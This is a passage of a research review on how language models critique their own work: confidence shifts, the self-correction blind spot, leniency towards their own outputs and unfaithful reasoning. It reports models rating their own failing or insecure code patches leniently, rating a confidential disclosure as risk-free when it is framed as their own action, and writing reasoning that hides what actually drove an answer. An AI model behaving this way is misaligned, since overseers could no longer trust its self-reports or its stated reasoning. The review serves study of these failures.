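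When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, it changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have after opposing advice and 1.095 times as much after supporting advice. In the worked case, a factor of 2.58 would increase the fall in confidence from 0.17 to 0.43. Confidence in B would drop to about 0.37, and the model would switch to A when it should have stayed with B. This is only an illustration, because the factor is an average over many starting points and advisers.

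The confidence levels at which Gemma switched answers show the same thing without relying on an average ratio. When there are two options, Bayes' rule implies that a disagreeing adviser should change the model's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. The researchers found the confidence level at which Gemma's switching rate fell below 50%.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
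|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the prompt described the adviser as 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing. Its opinion should have had no effect, yet the model usually gave up answers in which its confidence was as high as 0.75. The transition was abrupt, with the model almost always switching below the threshold and almost always keeping its answer above it.

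The benchmark assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. But the prompt described an adviser trained on the same data, which suggests that the two tend to make the same mistakes. If so, the adviser's disagreement is weaker evidence against the model's answer than the formula implies, and the model should have changed its confidence even less.

### Stubborn and easily shaken

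These two results are compatible because different parts of the prompt cause them. A model becomes more confident and holds on to its answer when it can see that answer, but loses confidence when an adviser disagrees, even an unreliable one. A prompt may contain the answer, the disagreement, both or neither.

The next table gives the average difference between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the correct Bayesian value. Positive numbers mean overconfidence and negative numbers mean underconfidence.

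| Prompt contains | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Own answer only | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Opposing advice only | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Own answer and opposing advice | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

In the two Gemma models, the confidence boost from seeing their own answer nearly cancels their overreaction to opposing advice when both are present. Gemma 3 27B ends up with almost exactly the right confidence, so anyone who tested it only in that condition would wrongly conclude that it weighs advice well. After subtracting the boost from the visible answer, the researchers found that Gemma 3 12B still overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of 2.0. That correction assumes that the two effects add up, which is doubtful when confidence is already close to 1.

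GPT-4o is the clearest example of a model that rarely changes a visible answer without advice but usually changes it when an adviser disagrees. The original latitude questions were too easy for GPT-4o, so the researchers moved the options closer together until it got 77.9% right. Without advice, it changed 0.7% of its answers when they were visible and 35.2% when they were hidden. When the adviser disagreed, seeing its answer made little difference, and it changed 83.8% of visible answers and 87.9% of hidden ones.

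The early reasoning model o1-preview behaved more like Gemma. When given opposing advice, it changed its answer in 81.8% of cases with the answer hidden and 36.2% with it shown. OpenAI does not give access to the scores needed to calculate this model's confidence, so we don't know whether seeing its answer also made it more confident. The sample was also smaller, at 150 questions per condition. Unlike the other models, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed. The researchers did not analyse that model further.

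Kumaran and colleagues kept both findings in the journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The models in the 2025 preprint are now old, and no one appears to have run the full two-turn design on the leading models of 2026.

The experiment provides less evidence about what causes the two effects. Training on human preferences may contribute to the overreaction to criticism, because it can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with others at the expense of accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues consider this explanation possible but incomplete. They would expect a sycophantic model to overvalue support as well as opposition, but these models gave support roughly its proper weight. They suggest that future work test the explanation more directly by comparing models before and after preference training.

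In a self-critique loop, the effect on the model's confidence depends on what the review adds to the prompt. The prompt always contains the draft, labelled as the model's own, which pushes confidence up. Only a contradiction pushes it down, so a review that finds no fault leaves the model more confident. A user who asks "are you sure?" may contradict the draft enough to make the model abandon a right answer, which *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) tries to prevent.

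### Confidence in debates

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that models became more confident when debating an opponent, which is surprising given how strongly the models above reacted to a single disagreeing adviser. They ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and the rebuttal had to quote the opponent's claims and answer them. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100, as a bet.

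The researchers then repeated the debates in three versions, with identical copies of a model on both sides. In the first, they told the debaters that their opponent was equally capable. In the second, they also told the debaters that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. In the third, they showed each side the other's bets.

| Set-up | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
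| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical copies, told the odds were even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Identical copies, bets public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

The models' estimates of their own chances of winning are too high regardless of how the debates are judged, because one side wins each debate and well-calibrated estimates must therefore average 50% across both sides, however much each side knows. In debates between different models, the final estimates averaged 83.3%, and in 61.7% of those debates both sides put their own chance above 75%. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, averaging 65%, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

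The version with stated odds comes closest to a pure test of escalation, because the models' average confidence started at the correct value, 50.0%, and then rose. Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 36% and Qwen-Max at 43%, so part of the rise may come from these two correcting estimates that were too low, but that cannot explain why the average finished above 50%. Most of the increase came between the opening and the rebuttal, and the last step, from 55.8% to 57.1%, may be chance.

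It is less clear how much this tells us about self-critique. The debaters estimated their chance of winning, and a debater can think a motion is false but still expect to win because the opponent is weak or the judge is easily impressed. The researchers also assigned the debaters' positions, so choice-supportive bias in the strict sense cannot explain the rise.

That second limitation also makes the result relevant to rationalization as defined earlier, because a model that receives a conclusion, writes arguments for it, and then rates its position more highly is doing something close to that. Arguing for a position may be enough to raise confidence in it, whoever chose it. The design cannot confirm this, because in all four set-ups the models wrote a speech before every bet. Their confidence might have risen because of their own speeches, because the opponent's arguments looked weak, or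 because debaters are expected to sound sure of victory near the end of a debate. A neutral model that estimated each side's chances after every round, without writing speeches, would help separate these explanations.

The order of the speeches does not seem to explain the models' confidence. Each model placed its bet before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so it always judged its latest argument before the opponent had answered it. But the information each model had became less one-sided as the debate went on. At the opening, the model had seen only its own speech, and by the end it had seen three of its own and two of its opponent's. If one-sided information were responsible, confidence should have fallen from round to round, but it did not.

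Opposition over several rounds can also lower confidence. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) repeatedly tried to persuade models to change their beliefs and recorded their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5. When a model eventually changed its belief, its confidence had started at 4.2 on average and fallen in every round until the change. Models that started less confident changed their beliefs sooner, as in the two-turn experiment. In the debates, by contrast, each model is instructed to defend its side and writes a new case for it each time. This difference could explain the opposite trends, but that has not been tested.

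### Confidence in groups that look for the right answer

Group discussions of ordinary questions avoid the two main problems with the debate results, because the models choose their own answers and state how confident they are that those answers are right. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied such discussions among open-weight models, usually three, five or seven at a time, on questions about medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects. The models first answered independently and stated their confidence. In later rounds, usually five at most, each model saw the others' answers, confidence and explanations before revising its own.

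Confidence rose by 10.49 points between the first and last rounds in discussions that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.54 points in those that ended with a right one.

| Final answer | First round (calculated) | Last round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.56 | 93.10 | 5.54 |
| Wrong | 78.85 | 89.34 | 10.49 |

After discussion, confidence rose about twice as much in the groups that ended up wrong as in those that ended up right. This is mostly what we would expect, because the groups that ended up wrong started lower and had more room to rise. As a share of the distance to 100, the gains were similar, at 50% for the groups that ended up wrong and 45% for those that ended up right.

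A more serious problem is that confidence becomes a weaker guide to which answers need checking. In the first round, it differed by 8.7 points between discussions that would go wrong and those that would not. By the last round, the gap was 3.8 points.

Pitre and colleagues also found that agents became more confident after switching answers, by 10.56 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and 7.42 points in those that ended with a wrong one. Commitment to an earlier answer cannot explain this rise, because the agents had given that answer up. A more likely cause is agreement with the rest of the group. Agreement would be a good reason for confidence if the agents had reached the answer independently, but after the first round each had read the others' answers before revising its own.

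## Why models miss errors in work they take to be their own

A model that becomes more confident when it sees its own answer may also be worse at finding errors in it. Researchers test this by showing a model the same error and changing only whose work it appears to be. If the model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in a user's message but not in its own reply, the failure can't be due to ignorance of arithmetic.

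Three things can make a text look like the model's own work. The prompt may say that the model wrote it, as in "your previous answer". The text may appear in the model's turn rather than the user's. Or the text may be familiar, in that the model assigns its wording a high probability, as it usually does with text it wrote itself. All three tend to occur together in a self-critique loop, so an experiment has to vary them separately to isolate their effects.

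### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models respond differently to an error in their own turn than to the same error in the user's turn. The chat template only marks whose turn it is, so researchers can write the opening of the model's turn themselves and let the model continue. In the internal condition, Tsui put a wrong answer in the model's turn. In the external condition, Tsui put the question and the same wrong answer in the user's message, and the model replied in a new turn. In Tsui's example, the model ended its turn without comment after "The answer is 3" but corrected the sentence when it came from the user.

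The benchmark, which Tsui released in July 2025 and later revised, has three sets of errors. The first contains 286 trivial questions like the one above. Another has 1,313 solutions to GSM8K problems into which GPT-4.1 introduced a mistake, and the last has 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui counted how often a model still reached the right final answer and defined

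blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Suppose a model corrects 80 of 100 errors when they appear in the user's message but only 20 when the same 100 appear in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75, meaning it makes three quarters fewer corrections when the errors look like its own. If it corrects none of the errors in the user's message, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

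The average blind spot across 14 open-weight, non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Two closed models that allowed the same insertion, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%.

Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be high even when the drop in percentage points is small. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 65.2% to 1.9% on the school arithmetic, a drop of 63 points and a blind spot of 0.97. On the harder mathematics it fell only 16 points, from 18.1% to 2.0%, but its blind spot was still 0.89.

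Nobody in this experiment asked the model to check anything. A user who writes a wrong answer under a question more or less invites the model to respond to it, but nothing prompts the model to respond to a sentence it has just written itself. The 64.5% figure therefore measures how often models fail to correct themselves unprompted, and it can't be applied to a loop that asks for a critique.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate claim in an agent's reasoning and told the agent to audit its work. In the other conditions, they also repeated the claim verbatim, labeled as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the agent explicitly named and rejected the claim. With 30 problems per condition, the most effective of these labels raised this rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in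 the ten of twelve combinations of model and subject where the change was statistically significant.

The baseline had no repeated copy, so some of the gain may come from repetition, which draws attention to the claim. But repetition can't explain all of it. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the claim in none of 30 cases at baseline, in 1 when the copy was a calculator's output, in 18 when it was a user's message, and in 26 when it was a memory entry. Every copy had the same wording, so most of the difference came from the copy's role. The calculator result also shows that attributing the claim to an outside source is not enough by itself to make the model reject it reliably.

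Chen and colleagues found that relabelling exposed errors but did not improve final answers, because agents often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. Such omissions matter more to someone who relies on the written reasoning than to someone who only wants the answer.

### Errors the models made themselves

Planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes itself, so Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made in mathematics and factual questions. The formula is not useful here because the models had left all these errors uncorrected, so their internal accuracy is zero by construction. When the errors appeared in a user's message instead, the share that a model corrected ranged from 4.3% to 10.8%. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, corrected 9.9% of 274 mathematical errors.

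Tsui treats these shares as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. Some of the corrections may only reflect a second attempt at the problem, and a comparison with fresh answers would show this. The other 90% or so of the errors are ambiguous because the model may not have known enough to correct them. Moving an error out of the model's turn therefore helped these small models correct few of their real mistakes, however large the effect on planted ones.

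### One added word

Tsui next left the error in the model's turn and added the word "Wait" after it. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without training. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Prompt | Trivial questions | School arithmetic | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
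| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

A model can evidently correct text in its own turn once something prompts it to. But "Wait" hints that something is wrong, since people who interrupt themselves with it have usually noticed a problem. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the hint is always right, and the scores don't measure how the word affects the retention rate.

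### Leniency towards its own output

Grading is closer to what happens in a critique. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions from 0 to 10 and varied how the prompt presented each action. The main tasks were rating the correctness and security of code patches (proposed changes to a program) and the risk of actions such as sending an email or following a link. The researchers also used ethical dilemmas and multiple-choice questions.

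In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one reply. In the previous-turn condition, the patch was in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. The text of the patch was the same in each case, so a higher rating could not be due to a better patch.

For code correctness, the researchers ran each patch through the program's own tests and compared the model's ratings of passing and failing patches. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. The baseline AUROC was 0.99, which means the model would misorder about 1 in 100 such pairs. When the model rated its own work within the same conversation, the AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition,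 or about 8 and 11 misordered pairs in 100.

The ranking got worse because ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of passing ones, so models were most lenient where a critique is most needed. In one setting, they became five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the disclosure was presented as the model's own action. Equally large shifts toward harsher ratings were five to ten times rarer. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

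A prompt format could also make a model more generous to any text, no matter who wrote it. To test this, Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's output, placed in the rater's own turn. On code, models inflated their ratings mostly for patches they had written themselves. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the previous-turn format, the AUROC stayed at 0.99.

The bias was less consistent elsewhere. Some computer-use ratings shifted even though the rater had not produced the action. The results for essays that the models had not written are hard to interpret. Khullar and colleagues report in the text that ratings were more lenient overall, but their ranking of the ten models lists seven as harsher towards essays attributed to them. Their prompts were short, and they did not test long sessions with many turns.

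### Self-bias over rounds of refinement

In an older study, *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model becomes more lenient as it keeps revising. They ran six models of that period through ten rounds of feedback and revision on translation, constrained writing and mathematics. They defined self-bias as the average of the model's score for its own output minus the true score. Translation scores ran from −25 for a very poor text to 0 for a perfect one.

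In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. Its draft described four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored it −11. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but did not correct the errors about the animals. The human score was still −11, while GPT-4 gave the translation a perfect 0, a bias of 11.

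Xu and colleagues had a graduate student score 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before refinement and 50 after. The average bias rose in all three.

| Model | Bias in first drafts | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

The human scores showed no measurable gain in quality, although the translations became more fluent by an automatic measure. That may be part of the problem, since a more fluent sentence can look like a better translation.

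However, the procedure accepted a revision only if the model's own score went up, and this can make bias grow even without favouritism. If every translation deserves −10 and the model gives −5 or −15 at random, its first scores average −10 and are unbiased. Under this rule, a translation ends round one with −15 only when both scores were −15, which happens a quarter of the time. The average is then −7.5, a bias of 2.5, and after ten rounds it is almost exactly −5, a bias of 5. Xu and colleagues observed a similar effect without any revision. When LLaMA2-7B picked the translation it scored highest out of 32, its bias was 20.9, compared with 8.75 for a single translation.

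Selection can't explain the bias in the first drafts, because the model hadn't rejected anything yet. It could explain the later growth, but testing this would require accepting every revision regardless of its score. Xu and colleagues also found that larger models were less susceptible to the effect. In the LLaMA2 family, bias levelled off after the fifth round in the largest model but kept growing in the two smaller ones. No later study appears to have tracked self-bias over rounds in newer models.

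*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about findings of self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output over others'. A model may choose its own wrong answer only because the question is hard for it to judge. To test this, the researchers replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge still chose it. In reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This objection applies less to the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, because they compared two ratings of the same text.

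### Label, position or familiarity

Each comparison changes a different part of what makes a text look like the model's own.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Tsui, model's turn or user's message | Role and position together | Wording of the error |
| Chen and colleagues, copies of one claim | Role given to the copy | Wording, and the original claim in the agent's reasoning |
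| Khullar and colleagues, stated author | Written label | Text and position |
| Khullar and colleagues, swapped models | Who wrote the text | Position in the rater's turn |

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote a code patch had little effect on its ratings. When the patch stayed in the user's message and the prompt attributed it to the rater, another model or nobody in particular, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that attributing an answer to another model removed the choice-supportive bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that displayed labels mattered, in an experiment where some labels contradicted the real source. The tasks differ too much to settle the disagreement. A label may affect a model's judgment more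 when the answer is a bare letter, which gives the model little else to judge, than when it can inspect a whole patch.

Position has a strong effect in Tsui's experiment, but he notes that his design can't separate the effect of the role marker from that of the text's place in the conversation. He also tested whether the model's internal representation of the role matters. Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Tsui calculated the average difference in activations between internal and external errors, then subtracted a multiple of that average while the model processed an internal error. On school arithmetic, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The role representation therefore affects correction, although accuracy remained far below the 65.2% the model reached with external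 errors. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

Tsui's results seem to conflict with those of Khullar and colleagues on how models treat text from another source. Tsui's models ignored errors that GPT-4.1 had written into their turn, whereas Khullar and colleagues' models accurately rated other models' code in the same position. The difference may be that only the second group was asked to evaluate the text. When asked, a model does examine the text and is lenient mainly if it wrote the text itself. Otherwise, it tends to continue from whatever its turn contains. This remains a conjecture because no one has yet varied both the request and the author in the same experiment.

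Familiarity may contribute to the leniency, which was strongest for a model's own text. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Familiarity can't be the whole cause, because the patch has the same wording in the baseline, where ratings are harsher. But it could combine with position, for example by helping a model recognize that an earlier turn is its own.

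Tests of self-preference also suggest a limited role for familiarity. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own outputs even among the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity. The preference ratio, where 1 means no preference, was 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. On programming tasks, it reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognized as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed stylistic cues by having judges score selections. Each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the selections' quality and each judge's severity.

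In an earlier study, Xu and colleagues asked models to paraphrase another system's translations in their own style. All three models overrated the paraphrases more than the originals. A preference for familiar wording could explain this, but so could a failure to notice that paraphrasing had made the translations worse.

### Few examples of self-correction in training

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data in which speakers rarely correct themselves. People who write example answers for a training set usually submit a clean final version, so the data contains many replies that correct a user but few that state something wrong and then take it back.

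If this account is right, words such as "Wait" and "However" should be rare in ordinary training sets and common in those for reasoning models. Tsui counted them in eight sets. Typical examples in the ordinary sets had none, while the medians in two large sets of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. The comparison supports this account but can't establish it, because reasoning traces are also much longer, which inflates the count, and "However" often has nothing to do with correcting a mistake.

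The better test is to add the missing examples, which Tsui did by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, over 98% of them from subjects other than mathematics. The average blind spot on the three mathematical tests fell by 76.0%. On school arithmetic it fell from 0.97 to 0.35, but only part of that drop came from better self-correction. Accuracy on errors in the user's message also fell, from 65.2% to 55.6%, which shrinks the ratio. Had that accuracy stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 0.44, still a large improvement.

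The transfer from other subjects suggests the model learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics. Tsui attributes a large share of the effect to the corrections in the traces, but other features, such as working through wrong options one by one, may also have contributed.

Reasoning models, which were trained on many such traces, had small or negative blind spots, as the explanation predicts. Qwen3-14B can answer with or without long reasoning using the same weights. Its average accuracy after an internal error was 84.3% with reasoning and 11.7% without it, and adding "Wait" raised accuracy without reasoning to 86.8%. Training that includes corrections evidently doesn't remove the blind spot in every mode of the same model. The explanation also doesn't account for lenient grading, since Khullar and colleagues still found that bias in reasoning models.

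### The spectral account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's activations and use a matrix F to describe how it propagates during generation. The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues and gives the long-run growth factor per application of F. Over two applications, a disturbance of size 1 along the leading direction grows to 1.31 and then 1.72 if ρ = 1.31, but shrinks to 0.81 and then 0.66 if ρ = 0.81.

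The theory predicts a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. Petrova and Vejsiu report estimates that fit this prediction. They put ρ at 1.31 and the blind spot at 64.2% for Llama-3-8B, and ρ at 0.74 and the blind spot at 7.4% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Nobody else appears to have tested the prediction. Even if the estimates are accurate, they would show a correlation across models that also differ in training, and Tsui's explanation predicts the same correlation.

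The account of "Wait" is harder to accept. According to the theory, a correcting word works only if its strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds

(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

For a model with a blind spot, ρ is at least 1 and this threshold is zero or negative, so any word with an effect should pass it. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is then vacuous and say that training must first reduce ρ, but Tsui's models responded to "Wait" without training. To reproduce his result, they use ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof also derives the opposite inequality, in which the strength is below the threshold.

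The argument for the blind spot also has a gap. It treats an external error as fixed text in the prompt and an internal one as a disturbance that arises during generation. In Tsui's benchmark, the researcher inserted both errors as fixed text, so this difference can't have produced the 64.5% figure.

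## Whether a critique tests the answer or justifies it

The leniency described in the previous section could mean that models checked their work and missed errors, or that they would have approved the work anyway and wrote critiques to justify doing so. Only experiments on how models produce critiques can distinguish these explanations.

### What would show rationalization

Suppose a model reviews the draft answer "1 hour 45 minutes" to the train problem and concludes that it is right. A prediction test would try to predict this conclusion from the model's activations before the model writes any reasons. An omission test would change another part of the prompt, such as the label "your previous answer", and check whether the conclusion changes even though the reasons never mention the label. A substitution test would cut or alter the reasons and check whether the conclusion stays the same.

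None of these tests is conclusive on its own. We can predict that a competent model will approve "2 + 2 = 4", and removing its reasons won't change its answer, but the reasons may still be sound and may still describe how the model reached that verdict.

An answer that survives review is even weaker evidence that the critique only justified it, since the answer may be right. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compared models' answers with and without written reasoning. The answers stayed the same mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief. But unfaithful reasoning, which does not reflect what produced the answer, was more likely where the model's belief was weak. Counting unchanged answers would therefore tend to pick out questions where unfaithful reasoning is less likely.

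Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a form of the substitution test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. If the model already gives its final answer from a shortened version, it didn't need the missing sentences to reach that answer, and the reasoning may be post-hoc, or produced after the conclusion. They warn that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful.

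### Reasons that leave out the cause

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) ran an early omission test, comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without a hint. Models could switch to the hinted answer and write reasoning for it that never mentioned the hint. A reader would then wrongly believe that the model had chosen its answer because of the stated argument. The omission is misleading even when following the hint is sensible, as it can be when the hint is an expert's opinion, which is evidence.

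In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behaviour without planting a hint. They gave 15 leading models of the time pairs of questions such as "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" (an invented example). Giving the same answer to both questions is a contradiction, and the researchers discarded pairs where this was not clear. Models sometimes contradicted themselves and wrote a plausible argument for each answer.

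A model might do this honestly if it recalled different lengths for the rivers on different attempts. But random recall errors should push answers towards yes about as often as towards no, while a habit tied to the wording would push many pairs in the same direction. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that models often have such a habit and build arguments to fit it, though they did not trace the process inside the models.

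### Predicting the conclusion before the reasons exist

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, added a prediction test. They tested three small open-weight models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on multiple-choice questions from four datasets: MMLU (general knowledge), AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA (common sense). Each model answered every question without a hint, then once for each option with a hint towards that option.

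If a model answers A without a hint and B when the hint points to B, Mirtaheri and Belkin call the second response motivated. If it still answers A, the response is resistant, and if the hint points to A and it answers A, the response is aligned. Some switches could be accidents caused by any change to the prompt. With four options, random switches away from A would land on the two unhinted options twice as often as on the hinted one, but switches to the unhinted options were uncommon.

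The researchers then trained probes, small programs that learn to predict something from a model's activations. The probes had to separate motivated responses from all the others using only the activations just before the reasoning began. They reached an AUROC (the ranking measure from the previous section) of 0.65 to 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. The responses did not openly mention the hint, except in one hint condition discussed below.

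A separate model, GPT-5-nano, read the complete reasoning to identify motivated responses. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned responses, it did about as well as probes run before the reasoning began. Probes run after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, although only slightly for Llama. In one case, Qwen switched from A to B after a hint. GPT-5-nano did not flag the reasoning, but the probe scored the response 0.954 for being motivated. A stronger model than GPT-5-nano might have narrowed the gap.

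The probes' predictions don't show that the models had chosen their answers before they started reasoning, because the probes may be detecting uncertainty about the question. A teacher who knows which pupils are unsure can similarly predict who will follow a hint before any of them has decided. Even the best scores are consistent with the reasoning affecting the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin have not established which features their probes use or whether those features cause the switch.

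They also tracked the hint through the reasoning. In one layer of Qwen, a probe could identify the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start. Accuracy fell close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, then rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But Qwen's and Gemma's final activations revealed the hinted option even when the model had resisted it, so information about a hint can be present without determining the answer.

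### What it takes to apply this to critiques

These experiments study reasoning that leads to an answer, but a critique comes after the answer. Applying the results to critiques means assuming that a draft influences a critique as a hint influences reasoning, even when the model is told to look for faults and even when the draft shows full working, which gives the reviewer more to check than an answer letter alone.

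One of Mirtaheri and Belkin's three hints resembles a critique. They placed "The answer is (A)" in the model's own turn, then had the user ask it to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. This hint produced motivated responses more often than the other two, an expert's suggestion and a tag naming the correct choice. The result fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models favour answers labelled as their own.

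The wording of the request may explain part of the difference, though. "Explain your reasoning" implies that the model had reasons for choosing A, while the other prompts were only instructions to think step by step. This was also the only condition in which the researchers kept responses that mentioned the hint, so it is weaker evidence of omission.

For a direct test, researchers could give a model a mix of right and wrong drafts and try to predict from its activations which ones it will approve. They would have to analyze the right and wrong drafts separately, because a model that checks its work well also gives predictable verdicts. They could then vary whether each draft is labeled as the model's own, to see whether ownership affects the verdict. No one appears to have published such a test.

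### How often reasoning models change their answers

Reasoning models review their answers without a separate prompt. In *First Try Matters*, more than 90% of reflections reaffirmed an answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

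These figures include answers that were already right, so another experiment in the same study gives a better idea of what happens to wrong ones. The researchers used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it produced its first candidate answer, and compared the accuracy of these first answers with that of the full reasoning. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

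| Problems | Stopped at first answer | Full reasoning | Gain as share of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |
| Average | 80.9% | 84.7% | 20% |

The extra reasoning corrected about a fifth of the wrong answers, after subtracting any right answers it made wrong. This figure is probably a little too high, because the detector may sometimes stop the model before it has really answered. But a review that only justified the first answer would correct none of them.

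Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied reflections that merely affirm what the model has already written, usually after correct steps. They used another model to classify the reflections in 500 solutions, and it was right 80.6% of the time in a hand-labelled sample. Affirming reflections tended to begin with a word that the reasoning model had given a low probability. When the researchers repeatedly sampled continuations from these points, the reasoning model sometimes reflected and sometimes went on with the solution.

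They then blocked the word "wait" whenever its probability was low. This shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% while keeping accuracy nearly the same. By the substitution test, much of the removed text played no part in producing the answers. But that text may have been redundant without being a rationalization, since checking a right answer twice also leaves it unchanged.

Their opening example shows that affirmation isn't always harmless. The problem asks how many ways three mathematics books and five English books can be arranged on a shelf if each group must stay together. The correct count is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440, because the two groups can go in either order. In the passage shown, the model calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds, "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is right, but the 6 includes arrangements that split up the English books. Whatever the model finally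 answered, this affirmation confirmed the arithmetic but did not test the assumption behind it.

### Recovering from planted thoughts

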